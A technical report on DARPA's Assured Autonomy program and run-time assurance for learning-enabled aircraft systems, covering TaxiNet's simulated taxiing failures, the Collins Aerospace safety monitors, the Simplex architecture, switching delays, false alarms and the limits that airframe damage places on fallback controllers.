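Under current certification rules, a manufacturer finishes collecting evidence before a system enters service. In 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, presented Assured Autonomy, a program to continue this work during operation. It concerned learning-enabled components, the parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* describes the goal as continual assurance, in which engineers provisionally assure the system at design time, then monitor and update that assurance as the system and its surroundings change.

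### Conditional evidence

Evidence about a trained network usually holds only under certain conditions. For example, if a network that estimates an aircraft's position from runway images passes every test, but all the tests used clear daylight, the results support a claim only about clear daylight. Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, called the results expected from learning-enabled systems "conditional evidence" and paired them with monitors that run during operation.

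The stability proofs for adaptive controllers also hold only under certain conditions. A flight computer could check that the aircraft stays in the region where a network is accurate, but checking that damage has not reversed the effect of a control would be much harder.

The program had four technical areas:

1. Tools for designing and verifying learning-enabled systems, which produce the conditional evidence.
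2. Monitors that watch the conditions, and learning algorithms that respect safety limits.
3. Dynamic assurance cases, which are safety cases that a computer can re-evaluate during operation.
4. Vehicles and test problems on which to try the other three.

Neema's briefing also gave targets for three phases, the first lasting 18 months and the others 15 months each.

| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
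|---|---|---|---|---|
| State dimensions a tool can handle | 10 or more, without learning | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learning-enabled components | None | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Monitoring overhead | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in the assurance case | Not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | A tenth | A hundredth | A thousandth |

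The figures were illustrative, and proposers had to supply their own measures. Meeting the last target would leave 10 to 100 physical trials. Even 100 trials without a failure would show only that the failure probability is below about 3 per cent, so nearly all the confidence would have to come from proofs, simulation and monitoring.

### TaxiNet and its failures in simulation

Boeing supplied the aircraft problem, which was to taxi along a runway's centreline without a pilot. Its experimental system, TaxiNet, uses a camera on the right wing. From each image, a neural network estimates the distance $p$ from the centreline and the heading error $\theta$, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's. The version in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) has 24 layers.

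A handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives one version, in metres and degrees:

$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta.$$

If the aircraft is 5 metres to one side of the centreline and pointing 10 degrees away from it, the controller commands 8.1 degrees of steering back towards the centre. The controller follows the network's estimate of the centreline, so if the position estimate is always wrong by 1.5 metres, the aircraft settles 1.5 metres from the real one. A constant error of 2.5 degrees in the heading estimate has the same effect.

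Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley testers which images it had used for training, so they could not aim for known gaps. Their program varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, rain and time of day. In each 30-second run, the aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and had to come within 1.5 metres of it within 10 seconds, then stay there.

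In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met this requirement only 55.2 per cent of the time, and in 9.1 per cent the aircraft left the runway. Fremont and colleagues traced the failures to several causes:

- In the early morning, the light was too dim.
- Near 1,450 metres along the runway, another runway crossed it and hid the markings, and the aircraft veered off completely.
- On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

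They then repeated the failed cases using the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network had caused the failures, not the steering controller.

Next they retrained the network on the same number of images, chosen in different ways.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
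|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random mix of conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread mix of conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Repairing a single weakness was harder. When Fremont and colleagues further trained the network from the second row with added images of the intersection, its success rate fell from 82 to 73 per cent. They concede that a 14 per cent failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing never intended to deploy.

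### The Collins monitors

A team led by Collins Aerospace left the network as it was and built protection around it. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors:

- The GPS monitor adds up measured velocity to track the distance from the centreline. It is the preferred source.
- The computer vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate.
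- The inertial monitor adds up measured acceleration, starting from the last good position. It is the last resort, because a constant acceleration error of only 0.01 metres per second squared grows into a position error of 1.5 metres in 17 seconds.
- The confidence monitor judges whether the camera image resembles the training data. It helps the system to return to normal after an intervention.

A selector picks the most trustworthy position estimate, and a contingency manager then orders normal speed, slow speed or a halt. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

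The command to slow down avoids many unnecessary stops. Suppose the aircraft is moving at 5 metres per second, is pointing 10 degrees off the runway heading and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 12.5 metres to stop and drifts 2.2 metres sideways while braking. At half the speed, it needs 3.1 metres and drifts half a metre, so the network has more time to correct itself before the aircraft must halt.

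The team simulated a defect by training the network only on morning images and running it at four in the afternoon. They also trained a network on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer's presentation doesn't give the number of runs or unnecessary stops, so these results are evidence that the architecture can work, but they don't show how reliably it works. The fixed times of day suggest that these runs took place in the simulator.

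### What ran on real vehicles

Other taxiing tests used a small real aircraft. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the assurance software detected an obstacle and steered the aircraft around it. The software also detected when the camera image became noisy or blocked, and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.

On land, HRL Laboratories first confirmed predicted failures in simulation, then put its tools on a Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle, which had to follow a path and avoid obstacles. A third group worked on an underwater vehicle that inspects structures on the seafloor. In its account, DARPA does not state whether the group ran that vehicle in the sea or in a simulator.

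The second phase moved to collision avoidance in the air. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) describe a Boeing network that plans a route around one other aircraft, which they assume does not react. The network succeeded in 98 per cent of more than 10,000 simulated encounters, and most failures began with the aircraft already too close together. It flew on a full-size Cessna 208 in 2021, but Osipychev et al. concluded that it needs an assurance monitor because of the 2 per cent failure rate.

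*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) shows the Collins team's monitor predicting the paths of both aircraft and choosing between the network's plan and one from a conventional planner. The demonstrations included a deliberately defective network. The verification tool Marabou also found a fault in Boeing's network, which did not turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum allowed distance. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a 2022 paper by Cofer and colleagues on a flight test of the network with its monitor.

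These aircraft demonstrations did not test adaptive flight control. Both networks had finished learning before the demonstrations. One estimated the aircraft's position for steering on the ground, and the other supplied waypoints to an existing flight controller.

### Dynamic assurance cases

A computer needs a numerical measure to update a safety case during a taxi run. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) calculated one such measure in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, the probability that the taxiing aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline.

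The model divides the true position into nine intervals and updates the probability of each one from the camera image, the network's estimates and the previous position. It also uses an out-of-distribution monitor, which detects inputs unlike the training data, and gives less weight to any image the monitor flags. The model can forecast these probabilities a short time ahead.

When the inputs are unfamiliar, the model assigns equal probabilities to all nine position intervals, which Asaadi and colleagues consider an advantage. But seven of those intervals lie within 2 metres, so the model would still give a 78 per cent chance that the aircraft is where it should be. A threshold for intervening must be well above 78 per cent.

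Asaadi and colleagues left updates to the assurance case itself for later work and thought the written argument should be revised between missions. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) took this further by using safety measurements to revise the risk assessment behind a safety case, again with taxiing as the example.

### Results against the 2017 targets

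DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022) announced a successor program and summarised what Assured Autonomy had produced: verification tools, monitors with recovery strategies, and a framework for assurance cases. The summary was written while Assured Autonomy was still running and gives no figures for the program's targets.

Other evidence allows only a rough comparison. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) describes the computing overhead of a confidence monitor in the taxiing prototype as moderate. None of the six reachability tools in the 2026 comparison handled a 12-state quadrotor with one network. The final target was 100 dimensions with four to six learning-enabled components. Some methods may reach 100 dimensions on easier problems, but closed-loop verification of an aircraft has not reached that scale.

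Researchers kept using the taxiing test problem after the program ended. *SAVER* (2024) used TaxiNet with noisy images and found that the aircraft could not get within 1 metre of the centreline with 90 per cent likelihood after 100 metres of taxiing. The 2025 Hamilton–Jacobi analysis of a taxiing aircraft studied nearly the same problem.

### The Simplex architecture

The Collins design is an example of run-time assurance. The best-known form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha based on the idea of "using simplicity to control complexity". In the basic version, which Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) describe in *RSimplex*, a complex controller that nobody has fully verified normally flies the aircraft, and a switching rule hands control to a simple, trusted controller when necessary. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this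 arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

Sha (2008) describes certified aircraft in which an autopilot approved to Level A, the highest level, takes steering commands from a guidance system too complex to be approved above Level C. Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16 also works this way, with the human pilot as the unverified controller.

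The switching rule depends on the recoverable set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this as a set of states that all satisfy the safety limits and from which the trusted controller keeps the aircraft in the set. Engineers must prove both properties. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) uses an ellipsoid from a Lyapunov function, and *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, uses barrier certificates. These methods are hard to apply to large networks and adaptive laws, but here they only have to cover a simple controller with fixed gains.

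The switching rule also works regardless of why the complex controller fails. In the earlier drift example, the state stays small for almost two hours before the oscillation starts to grow. A Simplex monitor would allow the drift, then switch when the oscillation approached the edge of the recoverable set. Adding a limit of 10 on the gain would give a warning after about 28 minutes.

### How delay shrinks the recoverable set

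A monitor has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still recover. In the earlier actuator-limit example, $\dot x = 2x + u$ with $|u| \le 1$, a trusted controller with the fixed gain of 5 recovers from any state with $|x| < 0.5$.

Suppose the switch takes effect $\tau$ seconds after the measurement. In the worst case, the faulty controller applies full control in the wrong direction during this time, so $\dot x = 2x + 1$ and

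$$x(\tau) = \left(x_0 + \tfrac12\right)e^{2\tau} - \tfrac12.$$

This must stay below 0.5, so the monitor has to switch before the measured state reaches $e^{-2\tau} - 0.5$. A simpler rule, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, takes the limit of 0.5 and subtracts the delay times the maximum rate of change, which is 2 here.

| Delay | Exact switching limit on $\lvert x\rvert$ | Limit from the simpler rule |
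|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 s | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 s | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 s | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 s | 0.05 | None |

With a delay of 0.35 seconds, no state is safe enough to leave the complex controller in charge. The delay includes the wait until the next check as well as the computing time. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for robot software, therefore switches when the system could leave its safe set within two monitoring periods. A monitor that runs every 0.05 seconds needs enough safety margin to cover 0.1 seconds.

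Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, note that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no deadline for correcting a dangerous course. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a tradeoff between two switching rules. Recoverable sets computed in advance are quick to check but often too cautious, while computing reachable sets in flight is less cautious but takes more computing power.

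### Run-time assurance on an F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid storing a large recoverable set. Their system repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state $x$ and calculates

$$h_I(x) = \min\Bigl\{h_b\bigl(\varphi_b(T,x)\bigr),\ \min_{0\le t\le T} h\bigl(\varphi_b(t,x)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

Here $\varphi_b(t,x)$ is the predicted state after $t$ seconds of the manoeuvre, and $h$ is the margin to a limit, such as the height above a minimum altitude. $h_b$ is positive inside a small set of states, such as those near level flight, where the backup controller can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. If $h_I$ is positive, the manoeuvre stays within the limits for $T$ seconds and ends in that set. As $h_I$ approaches zero, the system blends the backup command into the pilot's to avoid a sudden switch.

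The system flew on VISTA, a modified F-16, in 14 scenarios over five flights. The aircraft stayed within its limits on g-force, altitude and horizontal position every time, even when the pilot tried to exceed them. This is stronger evidence than the taxiing demonstration because it comes from fast manoeuvres on a full-size jet. However, the system supervised a human pilot rather than a neural network. The proof also assumes that engineers already have a safe set for the backup controller and a correct model of the aircraft.

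### False alarms

A position monitor checks a clear limit, but an out-of-distribution monitor must detect whether an input is unfamiliar. One common method trains a second network to compress and reconstruct images from the training set. If the network later reconstructs an image poorly, that suggests the image is unlike those in the set.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) combined a runtime monitor with a braking manoeuvre in a taxiing simulation. At a risk tolerance of 5 per cent, the paper's statistical measure of false alarms was close to zero. More than 80 per cent of the interventions prevented a failure, and the rest may have been unnecessary.

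Even a low false-alarm rate per image can cause frequent interruptions. At ten images a second, a ten-minute taxi run produces 6,000 images, so a rate of 0.1 per cent gives about six false alarms. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove many of them, but the added 0.2 seconds of delay lowers the switching limit in the table from 0.50 to 0.17.

The monitor in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) raised no false alerts on TaxiNet when conditions matched the training data. However, it has no guaranteed limit on how long it takes to detect a change, because the method doesn't rely on assumptions about what form the change will take. Engineers therefore can't calculate a safe switching point from this monitor alone.

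DARPA acknowledged in its 2022 announcement that frequent use of the fallback prevents a system from completing its mission. An aircraft on a runway can fall back to stopping, but one in flight has to keep flying on its trusted controller, possibly with much worse handling.

### Shared sensors

A monitor adds little protection if it fails together with the component it checks. In the Collins design, the computer vision monitor and the network both depend on a camera view of the runway, so fog could cause both to fail. The GPS monitor is more independent, but it takes position corrections from the vision monitor. If the vision monitor misidentified another painted line as the centreline, a correction could introduce that error into the GPS monitor.

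*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a consistency check from GPS receivers, which use extra satellites to detect inconsistent measurements. The landing system's network locates features in an image and estimates the uncertainty of each location. Four runway corners, for example, give eight image coordinates, two more than are needed to determine the aircraft's position and orientation, so one misplaced corner would be inconsistent with the others. The check could miss an error that affects all four corners consistently, such as the network mistaking a taxiway for the runway.

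Cofer questioned whether engineers can always find a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, where the monitor can check the aircraft's position by GPS and the fallback is to brake. It is less clear what monitor and fallback would work for a controller that is learning to fly a damaged aircraft.

### Damage that invalidates the fallback

Engineers prove the recoverable set for a particular model of the aircraft, and damage can make that model inaccurate. If damage raises the coefficient in the scalar example from 2 to 4, the trusted controller can recover only from states below 0.25. A monitor designed for the original coefficient and a delay of 0.1 seconds would still wait until the state reached 0.32 before switching to the trusted controller, and by then no controller could recover the aircraft.

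This weakens the case for pairing an adaptive controller with a conventional fallback, since damage is the main reason for using adaptation. Rushby's suggestion to use adaptation on undamaged aircraft avoids the problem but gives up the benefit of adapting to damage.

Wang and colleagues' RSimplex makes the fallback controller adaptive. An additional monitor estimates how far the aircraft's motion departs from the model. The system switches to the fallback when this estimate passes a threshold or when the state is about to leave the recoverable set. One version of the fallback is an L1 adaptive controller. They prove that this controller keeps the aircraft's response within a fixed distance of an ideal one, and they calculate the recoverable set from the ideal response and that distance.

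The proof requires known limits on the damage's effects and a minimum time between failures. It also excludes sensor and actuator failures, so it would not cover a jammed elevator. Because the trusted controller is now an adaptive law, the manufacturer would have to certify the kind of software that Simplex was supposed to keep out of the trusted part.
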